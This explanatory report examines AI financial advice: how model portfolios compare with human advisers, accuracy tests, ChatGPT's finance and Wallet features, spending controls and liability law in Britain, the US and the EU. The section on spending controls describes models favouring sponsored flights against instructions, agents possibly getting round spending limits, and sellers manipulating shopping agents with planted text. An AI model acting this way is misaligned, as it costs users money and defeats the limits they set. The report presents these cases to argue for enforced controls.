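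Ross and Lo separate willingness to take risk from capacity for it, since American suitability standards require advisers to consider both. Someone who calls herself aggressive but needs all her money next spring is willing to take risk but lacks the capacity for it. People also overstate their risk tolerance when markets rise and understate it after losses. An AI that relies on what they report would tend to recommend more shares after prices have risen.

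Ross and Lo's test does not show how much weight each fact should carry, and they accept that no client has a single correct portfolio. They made the clients' characteristics almost unrelated to one another, which isolates the effect of each but produces some unusual clients, such as low earners with millions in savings. The finding is strongest for GPT-4o, where one answer decided almost everything, and weaker for GPT-5.4.

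Fieberg and colleagues nonetheless judged the portfolios generally suitable. Larger models responded more to the investor's characteristics than smaller ones. Some results were consistent with biases the models had inherited from people, such as home bias, a preference for shares from the investor's own country. *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, 2023), an earlier study by part of the same team, also found home bias, and found that GPT-4's advice changed little with how long the person planned to invest.

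### Compared with professionals

Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, showed ten fictional wealthy clients to 190 private banking advisers in Western Europe. The advisers chose a portfolio for each client, from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest), and their average choice was 3.68. ChatGPT and Gemini then judged the same clients, and both chose safer portfolios on average.

The size of the gap depended on the prompt. Some prompts included details about a human adviser, such as age, gender and personal investments, to see whether the AI would copy that adviser's tastes. Removing those details moved ChatGPT's average closer to the humans', to 0.19 below it, and Gemini's further away, to 1.15 below.

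*AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's Business School, 2026) summarises the published version, which covers nine models. Most set-ups were more cautious than the human advisers and responded less to differences between clients. One GPT-5.2 set-up closely matched the overall spread of human recommendations, and some newer models recommended more risk. Under the most cautious set-up's recommendations, £100,000 would have grown to about £189,100 after 20 years, 18% less than the £230,700 from the average human recommendation.

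That comparison leaves out the human advisers' fees. The two results correspond to growth of about 3.2% and 4.3% a year, so a fee of 1.03% a year would eliminate the advisers' advantage. A typical fee of 1% would reduce their result to about £190,300.

Advice to hold more shares scores better in these calculations because they are based on the assumption that shares will earn more. In the 2025 version, each step towards a safer portfolio reduced the return by about one percentage point a year and changed volatility over ten years by only about a third of a point. Someone investing for 20 years may well regret choosing a safer portfolio, but someone who needs the money in two years would care more about a bad year than about volatility over ten.

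Professionals are also an imperfect standard. Baeckström and Matkovskyy found that advisers who held more shares themselves tended to have clients who held more. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (2024), Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues found that professional and lay advisers responded to investors' characteristics broadly as theory suggests, but that their own portfolios also influenced their recommendations. The same team added language models to the comparison in *From Humans to Algorithms* (2026). According to Choukhmane and colleagues, the models responded far more to the investor's risk preferences than the humans did, and their answers contained a good deal of randomness.

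An AI whose recommendations match the human average can still give individual clients bad advice. If advisers recommend portfolio 2 to a widow living on her savings and portfolio 6 to a young surgeon, an AI that recommends portfolio 4 to both has the same average, but its recommendation suits neither client. The King's researchers therefore want each model tested client by client. They favour having AI write a first draft that a professional can overrule. In the German savings bank study, however, bankers who could overrule the model were no more accurate than the model alone.

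### One client, several models

The choice of AI can affect the advice more than where the customer lives. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* describes a test that gave leading models the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, using the local language in each. The models' explanations mentioned local circumstances, but the advice was nearly the same across countries and varied with the model. The models also did not account for the household's assets and debts, even when the question stated them.

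*Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT models were moderately aggressive by default and gave the most variable answers, that Gemini was moderately risky and very consistent, and that Llama, Meta's model, was more cautious. But Gemini was the most cautious model in Baeckström and Matkovskyy's test, so how bold or cautious a model seems may depend on its version or the wording used. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor: Same Client, Different Advice* (2026), newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) chose conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolios for the same 1,000 invented investors.

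### Compared with the facts

The 2025 test by Which? also covered law, health and travel. In 2026 Which? ran a smaller test on money alone. It put 15 common questions, chosen from search trends, to the free versions of five AI tools, on topics including pensions, debt, tax and mortgages. In-house specialists marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility.

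| Tool | Accuracy (%) | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67 | 68 |
| Copilot | 66 | 66 |
| Google AI Overviews | 61 | 63 |
| ChatGPT | 58 | 60 |
| Perplexity | 58 | 60 |

An accuracy score of 67% means that the markers gave an average of about 13 out of 20, not that 67% of the answers were right. A mostly correct answer with one dangerous mistake could therefore score the same as a vague one.

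The tools did best on questions with stable answers that are easy to find, such as how much the state pension is worth, and badly on questions whose answers change often. ChatGPT made up a savings product, and Copilot and Google AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. When a question about travel insurance did not mention Britain, three of the tools gave information that suited Americans.

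Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said its own tests of ChatGPT with web search turned on gave different results. Which? did not name the model behind each tool, so nobody can tell whether a later version has fixed the errors. Josh Wilson, who ran the test, told Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that it was a snapshot. He argued that it was still useful, because the scope for harm would be enormous even if only one user in twenty received such answers.

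OpenAI reported results from its own benchmark when it launched a personal finance feature in ChatGPT in May 2026. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the feature's default model, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. More than 50 finance professionals helped develop the criteria and grade the answers, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). The tasks were challenging, so the scores are hard to compare with those from the everyday questions that Which? asked.

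The score is a weighted mix of response quality and accuracy, but OpenAI did not publish the weights. If the two counted equally, a 79 could mean 95 for quality and 63 for accuracy, or the reverse. An adviser with the first pair of scores would be more dangerous, since people tend to trust advice that is clear and well written. OpenAI also did not publish the tasks or the marking scheme, so outsiders cannot check whether the questions resemble those of ordinary households, how serious the errors were, or whether the 3.5-point gap between the two models could be chance. It also did not report how human advisers would score on the same tasks.

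### What a record of accuracy would contain

In the FCA's survey, a proven record of accuracy and reliability was the second most common condition for using AI with money. Investment returns are a poor test of this, because an adviser who is better by one percentage point a year could need about 400 years to prove it, as calculated earlier. Short-run returns can also favour riskier plans. If shares rise by 20% this year, the AI's plan to put £6,000 of the saver's money in them earns £1,200, while her own plan to put in £2,000 earns £400. The AI's advice would look better even if it had ignored what she told it about the car.

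Fieberg and colleagues found that the models' portfolios would have performed about as well as professionally managed ones. But tests on past prices can make the advice look better than it is, because a model learns from text written after many of those price movements and may favour investments that the text describes as successful. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, reports tests of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity on stock market predictions. The models' answers contained financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information, although the models could beat the market when people guided and supervised them. Picking winning shares is also a small part of what households need from an adviser.

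A more useful record would start with questions that have checkable answers, such as tax limits, the cost of a loan or which of two identical funds is cheaper. It would count serious errors separately from small ones and ideally estimate how much money each would lose. Moving £10,000 from an account that pays no interest to one that pays 4% earns £400 in the first year, regardless of how shares perform. The questions would have to be new to the developer, who could otherwise train the model on them.

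The record would also need far more than 15 questions. If an AI answers *n* randomly chosen questions with no serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 15 such answers, the rate could still be nearly 20%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 answers with no serious error.

Questions without a single right answer need other tests. A grader could ask about the saver's £10,000 twice, once with the car and once without, and check that the advice changes. She could also change only the saver's gender and check that the advice stays the same. Asking one question many times would show how much the answer varies by chance. The Choukhmane and Ross experiments already do most of this with invented or simulated clients.

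The hardest evidence to collect is whether real users paid off expensive debts, kept enough cash, paid lower charges, or had to sell investments at a bad moment. Only the providers and the users' banks hold most of those data. A comparison would also need similar people who did not use the AI, because keen users may manage their money better anyway. Choukhmane and colleagues cite early evidence from Moss, Wegner and Zechman (2026) that investors using an AI-powered investment adviser acted on its recommendations. Investors who intervened more had worse returns for the risk they took, but that could reflect the kind of people who intervene.

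Any such record covers only one version of a model. GPT-5.6 Terra gave much the same lifetime advice as GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.4 weighed clients' circumstances quite differently from GPT-4o. Developers have also released stronger models since all of these tests. A provider that wants to offer customers a proven record would have to repeat the tests after each update and publish all the results, including any that got worse.

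## Products that read accounts and spend money: permissions and limits

People who cannot judge an AI's advice can still limit what it sees and what it can do with their money. Companies describe these limits in help pages, launch announcements and developer guides. These documents are good evidence of what a product offers, since customers would soon notice a missing feature, but they don't reliably show whether the limits hold when something goes wrong or how many customers use them.

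### What ChatGPT sees in a connected account

OpenAI opened a personal finance feature in ChatGPT to American Pro subscribers on 15 May 2026 and to Plus subscribers on 25 June. Americans on the free plan could use it too by early December, according to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*.

To connect an account to ChatGPT, the user signs in to her bank through Plaid, a company that passes financial data from more than 12,000 institutions to apps. She chooses which accounts to share. ChatGPT then copies the data and sorts her transactions into categories, usually within a few minutes, and later updates arrive automatically. Her credit report needs a separate connection to Experian, a credit bureau. She proves her identity on Experian's form, and ChatGPT receives her score and report each month.

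ChatGPT can use a person's balances, transactions, investments and debts to answer questions, but it cannot see full account numbers. These records supply figures that people often leave out. In the MIT experiment, most people gave no dollar amounts when they described their finances.

The data can still mislead. A bank may share a loan's balance but not its interest rate or due date. OpenAI also warns that a spending breakdown may count transfers and credit card payments as spending. If someone buys $1,000 of goods on a card and then pays the bill from her current account, a breakdown that counts both shows $2,000 of spending.

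Bank records don't show a user's plans, so ChatGPT also stores "financial memories", which are facts the user has told it about their goals and commitments. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who is saving to buy a car early next year. This could solve the problem for the saver with £10,000, as long as she thinks to mention the car.

ChatGPT's finance feature cannot move money, pay bills, trade, change retirement contributions, or open or close accounts. This is the lowest level of delegation, where the AI only recommends. The limits apply only to this feature. Other companies offer ChatGPT plug-ins that can place trades, each with its own account connection and way of confirming a transaction. A user who has read that the finance feature cannot trade might not expect that a plug-in in the same chat window can.

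### What disconnecting removes

A user can disconnect at any time, but her information sits in several places, and disconnecting clears only some of them.

| Information | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Data copied from bank accounts | Disconnecting the account; OpenAI and Plaid delete the data within 30 days |
| Credit report | Disconnecting Experian; OpenAI deletes the report within 30 days |
| Figures that appear in past chats | Deleting those conversations |
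| Financial memories | Deleting them on the Finances page |
| Tax documents from the feature's tax estimate | Deleting each file; the estimate itself remains |

If a user asks ChatGPT for a plan to clear a $9,000 card debt and later disconnects her bank, ChatGPT deletes its copy of her transactions within a month, but the conversation stays until she deletes it. If ChatGPT also saved the debt as a memory, she has to delete that too.

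ChatGPT has no separate setting for whether OpenAI may train its models on conversations about personal finances, so a user who allows training on her other chats also allows it on her conversations about debt. Temporary chats leave no history, but ChatGPT cannot access connected accounts in them, so she would have to type in any figures herself.

When someone uploads a tax document during a tax estimate, ChatGPT extracts the figures and aims to remove Social Security numbers before passing anything to the model. This extra protection does not cover files the person uploaded earlier or in another conversation, or documents that ChatGPT finds in their email.

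### Which worries this answers

Distrust of what AI would do with personal information was the most common barrier in the FCA's survey. The finance feature addresses some of the worries behind that distrust better than others.

Read-only access is the clearest reassurance because it addresses the fear that the AI will take or misdirect money. It is also the easiest to check, since any payment would show up on a bank statement. Deletion is partly reassuring, because a user can disconnect her accounts but has to trust that OpenAI and Plaid have deleted their copies of her data.

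The training setting controls only whether a customer's data is used for training. ARY News' *ChatGPT personal finance feature tracks your spending and bank accounts* pointed out at the launch that OpenAI had not specified what other protections apply. Other uses of the data could also harm customers. OpenAI plans to work with partners such as Intuit, which makes tax and finance software, so that users can go from a credit card recommendation to an application without leaving ChatGPT. The AI would then know a customer's debts and income while recommending products that other firms want to sell. In the experiments on biased advice, people rarely noticed such a conflict of interest, and no data setting would help them notice it.

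### From the Visa agreement to ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI handles spending through a different product. On 10 June 2026 it announced an agreement with Visa to let AI agents in ChatGPT shop for users. The agents would browse, compare and buy, while Visa would authorise payments and watch for fraud (Quartz, 2026). In *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*, Ortutay and Sweet (2026) reported that Visa was enthusiastic about agents that pay without human approval.

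Little of OpenAI and Visa's system for letting AI agents shop and pay existed yet. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* noted that there was no launch date, price or product, and that OpenAI's earlier attempt at shopping in ChatGPT, Instant Checkout, had failed. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), the companies did not know exactly what users would see. Visa (2026) was more definite about the controls, describing spending limits, restrictions on types of merchant and approval requirements that users would set and Visa would enforce.

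OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). It works with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and was at first available only to adult Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's personal AI agents, called dots, use it to make purchases. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she sees the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a token only after she approves. The token is a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number.

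ChatGPT Wallet launched with a rule that the user must approve everything. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reported that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely and set limits on spending, categories or time periods.

### One purchase with all three controls

Visa's developer documents describe how a purchase with limits would work, although Visa labels the system as still in development. Suppose a shopper looking for running shoes sets a limit of $150, allows only shoe shops, and asks to approve anything over $100. If the agent finds a pair for $139, it needs her approval to buy them.

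| Step | Who checks what | How she can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| She adds her card | Her card issuer confirms her identity; Visa creates a token that only this agent can use | Remove the card |
| She gives the instruction | Her phone confirms it is her; Visa records the instruction | Change or cancel the instruction |
| The agent looks for shoes | No outside system; the model applies her wishes itself | Cancel the instruction |
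| The agent asks Visa for payment details | Visa checks the agent's digital signature, and checks the shop and the price against her instruction | Refuse approval, which she must give because $139 is over $100 |
| The shop requests payment | The shop's fraud software may refuse; Visa checks the shop's request against the agent's | Probably too late |
| The shop confirms the order | She checks the confirmation and her card statement | Return the shoes or dispute the charge |

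The table places the user's approval before the token, following the order in the Wallet. Visa describes two comparisons, in which the agent's request has to match the shopper's instruction and the shop's request has to match the agent's. If the agent had chosen a $189 pair, the purchase would have failed the first comparison. If the shop had tried to charge $159 for the $139 pair, it would have failed the second.

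A legitimate purchase can also fail. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, explains that shops have tuned their defences against automated checkouts and must now tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. OpenAI has asked shops to recognise its agents' signed requests and is working with fraud-detection firms, but a shop can still refuse an agent's purchase.

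A purchase can also pass every check and still be a bad one. The shoes may be the wrong size, or they may cost $95 at another shop. A seller may have paid for the agent to prefer them. The payment system compares the purchase with the customer's instruction, which included nothing about better offers elsewhere. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, models recommended overpriced sponsored flights, which would pass the same checks if they cost less than the customer's limit.

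With an approval threshold of $100 and no monthly limit, an agent could make ten purchases of $99 and spend $990 without asking. If the shopper adds a monthly limit of $300, she can lose at most $300 a month without being asked. The monthly limit is therefore a better measure of how much money she is trusting the AI with.

### Limits that a payment system enforces

A payment network can refuse any charge above $150, and the model cannot override it. A user can also tell the model not to spend more than $150, but that limit holds only if the model follows the instruction. Both limits may look the same in a chat window.

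The *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* from Cybersource, a payments company owned by Visa, gives the example of a customer who asks for black running shoes in size 10.5, sets a purchase limit of $150 and wants to see only shoes with positive ratings. The payment network can check the $150 limit because a payment request contains an amount and a merchant. It can't check the size, colour or ratings from that request, so the customer depends on the model for those.

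Instructions alone are weak protection for someone's money because models do not always follow them. In the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight even when instructed to consider only the customer. An agent might also look for a way around a spending limit to finish a task.

The text an agent reads can also mislead it. A shopping agent reads product pages, reviews and messages written by strangers, and it receives its user's instructions as text too. A seller can therefore write something meant to influence the agent, and the agent may give it too much weight. Mastercard, which sells payment controls, describes a viral video in which someone manipulated a shopping agent into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. One video is little evidence of how often this happens, but a $20 limit at the payment network would have blocked the sale, whether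 the agent had been tricked, had misread the price or had a fault.

Read-only access, as OpenAI describes it, is an enforced limit. If the connection to the bank can deliver data but cannot send a payment, misleading text in a transaction record cannot make ChatGPT send one, though it could still distort the advice.

Enforced limits have gaps of their own:

- A limit covers only the card it is attached to. It does nothing about a bank transfer, or about another card saved in the user's browser.
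- Visa needs to know that the shop the agent named is the shop that asks for the money. Visa lists a way of linking the two identities among the things that "must be available" for the system to work.
- Restrictions by type of merchant are crude. One of Visa's rules for business payments blocks all transactions at alcohol merchants, which would presumably not stop someone buying wine at a supermarket.

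A customer who sets a $150 spending limit can ask the provider which system would refuse a $151 purchase. If only the AI would refuse it, the limit is just an instruction that the AI could fail to follow.

### Other networks, banks and brokers

Business payments have long had enforced limits. Visa's *Getting Started*, a guide to its fraud controls for company cards, describes rules that apply when a card is used, covering spending, merchant category, location, sales channel and business hours. An employer who doesn't fully trust an employee with a card has much the same problem as a shopper using an AI agent, so card networks are mostly adapting controls they already have.

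Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025 and promised consumers "complete control" over what an agent may buy. It has since described Verifiable Intent, a record of what the customer authorised. If the customer was present, the record shows that she approved the basket and the payment. If the agent acted alone, shops can use the record to decide whether to ask for further confirmation. The record is mainly useful for settling disputes afterwards. It may also discourage misuse, but it does not by itself block purchases the customer didn't authorise.

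Card networks also control which agents can take part. Visa requires companies that run agents to register and pass certification before they handle live cards, and it checks an agent's signature when the agent collects payment details. These checks confirm whose agent it is but don't assess how well it shops.

Banks and brokers differ much more from one another. Constantin reported that Schwab, a large American broker, and the bank JPMorgan are blocking AI agents, as are Amazon and United Airlines. The German bank Scalable Capital accepts trades through AI assistants. A block is also a very strict enforced limit, but customers have no say in it.

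The best-described controls are for card purchases, such as shoes and groceries. They do not apply to the saver with £10,000 who is deciding whether to move £6,000 from a savings account into a fund. She would need her bank or broker to enforce rules such as a minimum of £5,000 in cash and a ceiling on fund charges. Those rules would be harder to write than a spending limit, because a payment to her own investment account looks harmless whatever fund the money goes into.

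### The cost of asking every time

Requiring customers to approve each purchase is the simplest control, and the FCA's survey suggests that people want it. But it protects them only if they read each request, and someone who approves twenty purchases a week may soon stop reading them. Requiring a fingerprint confirms that the customer is present, but she can still approve a purchase without checking the total.

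A made-up example shows how asking a user for fewer approvals can protect her better. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases a month, 90 at $20 and 10 at $200, and one in fifty of each kind is a mistake that wastes the whole amount. Without any checks, she would lose an average of $76 a month. If she had to approve every purchase and caught 30% of the mistakes, she would lose about $53. If she approved only the ten large purchases and caught 90% of the mistakes among them, she would lose $40.

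| Rule | Approvals a month | Average loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No approvals | 0 | $76 |
| Approve everything | 100 | $53 |
| Approve purchases over $100 | 10 | $40 |

With these figures, requiring her approval for everything is better only if she still catches at least 47% of the mistakes by her hundredth approval. The real percentages are unknown and will differ between people. The result would also change if an agent's mistakes were mostly small, or if a dishonest seller learned to keep prices just under the threshold. Adding an enforced monthly limit to the threshold helps with that last problem.

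The content of the approval screen matters as much as how often it appears. The Wallet's screen lists the items, the total and the card. A customer can use it to spot a wrong item or a duplicate order, but not a cheaper shop that the agent passed over. The German bankers who reviewed an AI's loan ratings had a similar problem, since they saw only the facts the model had already used. An approval screen for an investment could show the assumptions behind it, such as how much the saver expects to need this year, so that she can check something she knows better than the AI does.

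Requiring approval can also make people more comfortable without making them safer. In the experiments on adjustable forecasts, participants were much more willing to use a model when they could change its answers by a trivial amount. An "approve" button may have the same effect, even on someone who approves every request.

Usage records could help settle this, but if customers approve 999 of every 1,000 purchases, the agent may be choosing very well or customers may not be reading the approval screen. A provider could find out by occasionally showing an obviously wrong order to customers who had agreed to such tests and counting how many refused it, without charging those who approved. It could also test its spending limits by instructing an agent to exceed them and checking that the payment network declines the transaction.

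## Who is answerable when the advice is wrong: law and complaints

A spending limit caps how much of a person's money an AI can lose. The law determines whether anyone has to compensate them for a loss, and respondents to the FCA's survey named this kind of protection more often than any other condition.

Suppose the saver also has £60,000 in an old workplace pension that charges 0.3% a year. She follows bad advice and moves it to a pension with the same investments and a 1.5% charge. If the investments grow by 5% a year before charges, she will have about £99,400 after 15 years instead of £119,200. The new pension is a dominated product, so her adviser cannot blame the loss on the market or her preferences. Her chance of recovering the money still depends on whether the advice came from an authorised adviser, her bank's AI assistant, a general-purpose chatbot or an agent that made the transfer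 itself.

Her pension is a pot of invested savings, which she can move as she likes. If it had promised her an income for life and been worth more than £30,000, the scheme would have had to check that she had received advice from an authorised adviser before transferring the money.

### The boundary of regulated advice

In Britain, Parliament and the Treasury decide which financial activities a business needs the FCA's permission to carry out, and the boundary around those activities is called the regulatory perimeter. The Mills Review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Guidance gives information or narrows the options without making a personal recommendation. For example, telling someone that a pension charging 1.5% is expensive is guidance, while telling them to move to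 a particular pension because of their age and plans is advice. Authorised firms can also offer targeted support, which means suggesting something to a group of people with similar characteristics without assessing each person's circumstances.

To be regulated, advice must also concern a particular investment, so the rules probably don't cover a chatbot that tells a saver to hold 60% in shares, but they may cover one that names a fund. The adviser must be acting "by way of business", and it is debatable whether a company that sells a general assistant is in the business of advising on pensions.

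The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but tools built to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The same pension recommendation could therefore be regulated in one app and unregulated in another. The lawyer Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's view in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, and which row of the next table applies depends on who is right.

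### One pension and four advisers in Britain

| Who advised her | Who owed her a duty | Where she can complain | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised adviser | The adviser's firm | The firm, then the Financial Ombudsman Service | The firm or its insurer, or a compensation scheme if the firm has failed |
| Bank's AI assistant | The bank | The bank, then the ombudsman | The bank |
| General-purpose chatbot | The developer, under ordinary law only | The developer, then a court | The developer, if she wins |
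| Agent that made the transfer | The firm behind it, with financial duties if it is authorised | As for the bank or the chatbot, depending on the firm | That firm, or possibly the new pension provider |

An authorised adviser must ask about a client's finances, aims and tolerance for loss, and recommend only what suits them. If the client complains, the firm normally has eight weeks to answer. The client then has six months to take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for clients and decides what is fair and reasonable. If the client accepts its decision, it binds the firm, and an award can exceed £400,000. If the firm has failed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which the industry funds, can pay up to £85,000. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) points out that a licensed adviser also carries professional indemnity insurance.

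She can generally complain within six years of the advice or, if later, within three years of when she should have realised that something was wrong. The three-year limit matters in a case like hers, because she has little reason to look at her pension's charges while it is growing.

The British Steel case shows how far these protections can fall short. Nearly 8,000 members left the company's pension scheme around 2017, many on the recommendation of authorised advisers, and the FCA later estimated that 46% of the advice to leave was unsuitable. In 2022 the National Audit Office reported that members who claimed through the compensation scheme had lost an average of about £82,600 each, and that because of its limits some did not recover their full losses. The FCA's formal redress programme did not begin until 2023.

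*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports the regulator's view that a bank and its senior managers remain responsible for its AI assistant, whether they built it or bought it. If the assistant recommends a pension to a customer personally, the bank must make sure it is suitable, as an adviser would.

Even if the assistant gave her only general information, the bank had to follow the Consumer Duty, FCA rules requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, offer fair value, and communicate so that customers can make informed decisions. She cannot sue the bank for breaking the Consumer Duty itself, because the FCA chose not to create that right, but the ombudsman can take the breach into account.

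A company might try to blame its AI for wrong advice, as Air Canada did. Its chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and savers would be wise to do the same, since an AI may answer differently when the bank tests it later.

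If the advice came from a general-purpose chatbot, neither the ombudsman nor the compensation scheme can help, though many people believe otherwise. Mills notes that consumer law may sometimes provide redress; for example, a paid service must use reasonable care and skill. But the saver would have to prove that the chatbot's developer fell short of that standard and that this caused her loss, and the developer would point to its warnings that the chatbot can make mistakes. If she noticed the charges after three years, she would have lost about £2,500. That is small enough for the simplified small-claims procedure, but she would still have to take a technology company to court.

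The new pension's provider is an authorised firm and has to offer fair value. She could complain about the 1.5% charge to the provider, and then to the ombudsman. The provider would not be answerable for what the chatbot told her.

Arranging an investment deal can require authorisation, just as advising on one can, so the owner of an agent that makes the transfer itself may need to be authorised. According to Albu, the FCA told technology companies in November that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them. If the owner should have been authorised and was not, the saver may have a claim against the pension provider that accepted the transfer.

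Russell Adams won a claim against his pension provider in 2021, after an unauthorised firm persuaded him to move a pension of about £50,000 into a new one and invest it in storage units. The Court of Appeal ruled that the firm had advised on the deal and arranged it, so the authorised provider could not enforce its contract with him and had to compensate him. A court could treat an unauthorised AI agent the same way. Courts can also let such a contract stand if that is fair, taking into account whether the provider knew about the breach.

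The ombudsman cannot take these cases, so its complaint figures will not show how often chatbots harm people in this way.

### The same pension in the United States

In the United States, the equivalent of the saver's transfer is moving money from an employer's plan, such as a 401(k), into an individual retirement account. A registered investment adviser owes the client a fiduciary duty, which means giving advice in the client's best interest and disclosing or removing conflicts of interest. Regulation Best Interest requires brokers, who are paid to carry out trades, to act in a customer's best interest when they recommend something.

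The United States has no equivalent of the British ombudsman for these disputes. A client can report the adviser to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which may investigate, but to recover her money she usually has to go to arbitration or court. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that a client who sues under the federal Investment Advisers Act can cancel the contract and recover fees but cannot claim damages. She would need to seek damages under state law. The fund that protects customers of failed brokers replaces missing cash and securities but does not compensate for bad advice.

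The fiduciary duty applies to robo-advisers too. In 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to the SEC, Schwab's robo-adviser had kept part of its clients' money in cash, which benefited Schwab, and the firm's own analysis showed this would leave clients worse off in most market conditions. The SEC set up a fund to pay the clients. The regulator found a conflict of interest that customers would struggle to see, but the payment came years after the conduct began.

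Banks are exempt from the Advisers Act, so the duty owed by a bank's AI assistant depends partly on whether the bank runs it through a registered investment firm. Whether the Act covers the developer of a general-purpose chatbot depends on whether the developer is in the business of advising on securities. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a publisher of impersonal investment newsletters was exempt. A chatbot that answers one person's questions about her own pension does not fit that exemption well, but its developer could argue that it sells a general assistant rather than investment advice.

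Contracts and warnings make it harder to claim compensation for wrong advice. OpenAI's American terms have limited its liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater, and have sent most disputes to arbitration. In 2025, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because of the warnings the user had seen.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's owner Alphabet, to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm, especially to children and teenagers, how they make money from users' engagement, and what they do with personal information. It used its power to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. The inquiry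 was not about financial advice. It could change what companies promise their users, but the FTC does not decide individual complaints.

### The same pension in the European Union

National law governs most workplace pensions in the EU. The EU's investment rules, known as MiFID II, apply when an adviser recommends moving money into funds or other securities. The adviser's firm must learn about the client's knowledge, finances, aims and ability to bear losses, and recommend only what is suitable. If the advice is to switch investments, the firm must also compare the costs and benefits and be able to show that the benefits are greater. The saver's new pension would fail that test because it has a higher charge and no added benefit.

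Under the rules, using an automated system to give advice does not reduce a bank's responsibility for checking that the advice is suitable. An AI agent that chooses and trades investments for a client within rules set in advance would probably count as managing the client's portfolio, which also requires authorisation and a suitability check.

A customer's route to compensation depends on where she lives. Ireland's financial services and pensions ombudsman makes binding decisions, while the mediator at the French markets regulator issues recommendations that a firm can refuse. EU compensation schemes for investors mainly cover assets that a failed firm cannot return, so they would not usually pay for bad advice.

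The boundary for general-purpose chatbots resembles the British one, because investment advice again means a personal recommendation about particular investments. The EU's AI Act lists insurance pricing and credit scoring as high-risk uses, but not investment advice. A new EU product liability law, which countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but does not cover purely financial losses. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The saver would therefore have to rely on her country's contract or negligence law.

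### When an agent buys the wrong thing

The rules on refunds for bank and card payments cover an agent's everyday purchases, but would not normally cover the pension transfer, which is an instruction to a pension scheme. British law distinguishes payments the customer authorised from those she did not. If a thief uses her card, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next working day and can leave her with no more than £35 of the loss, unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. The EU has almost the same rules, with a limit of €50.

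Suppose someone asks an AI agent to buy a ticket from London to Cardiff for this evening, for no more than £80. The agent buys a £70 non-refundable ticket for tomorrow.

| What happened | Did she authorise the payment? | Her likely position in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used her card details | No | The bank refunds her |
| The agent paid £70 for the wrong day | Probably | She has to claim from the agent's provider |
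| The agent paid £120, over a limit her bank had agreed to enforce | Probably not | The bank refunds her |
| The agent paid £120, over a limit she had given only to the agent | Unclear | She may have to claim from the agent's provider |
| A fake rail website tricked the agent | Unclear | Depends on what she had approved and how the agent paid |

Payment rules are a poor fit for mistakes by AI agents because they depend on whether the customer consented to the payment, while her complaint is that the agent carried out her instruction wrongly. Online payments usually require a security check that ties her approval to one amount and one recipient. She can't give that approval in advance when an agent will buy something next week from a shop she has never heard of. Mills concludes that the people who wrote the payment rules had a human approver in mind. The current system for giving apps access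 to bank accounts also relies on a person clicking "approve", so it does not suit an agent that acts over days or weeks.

British banks must also refund many people whom scammers tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. That protection is for people who were deceived, and it is uncertain how it applies when only their software was deceived.

American rules are, if anything, less favourable to the user. A payment from a bank account or debit card is generally not "unauthorised" if the customer gave the person who made it the means to access her account, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rule was written for cases such as a relative borrowing a card, and it defines a "person" as a human or an organisation. If a court applied the same reasoning to software, the customer would be responsible for the agent's mistakes.

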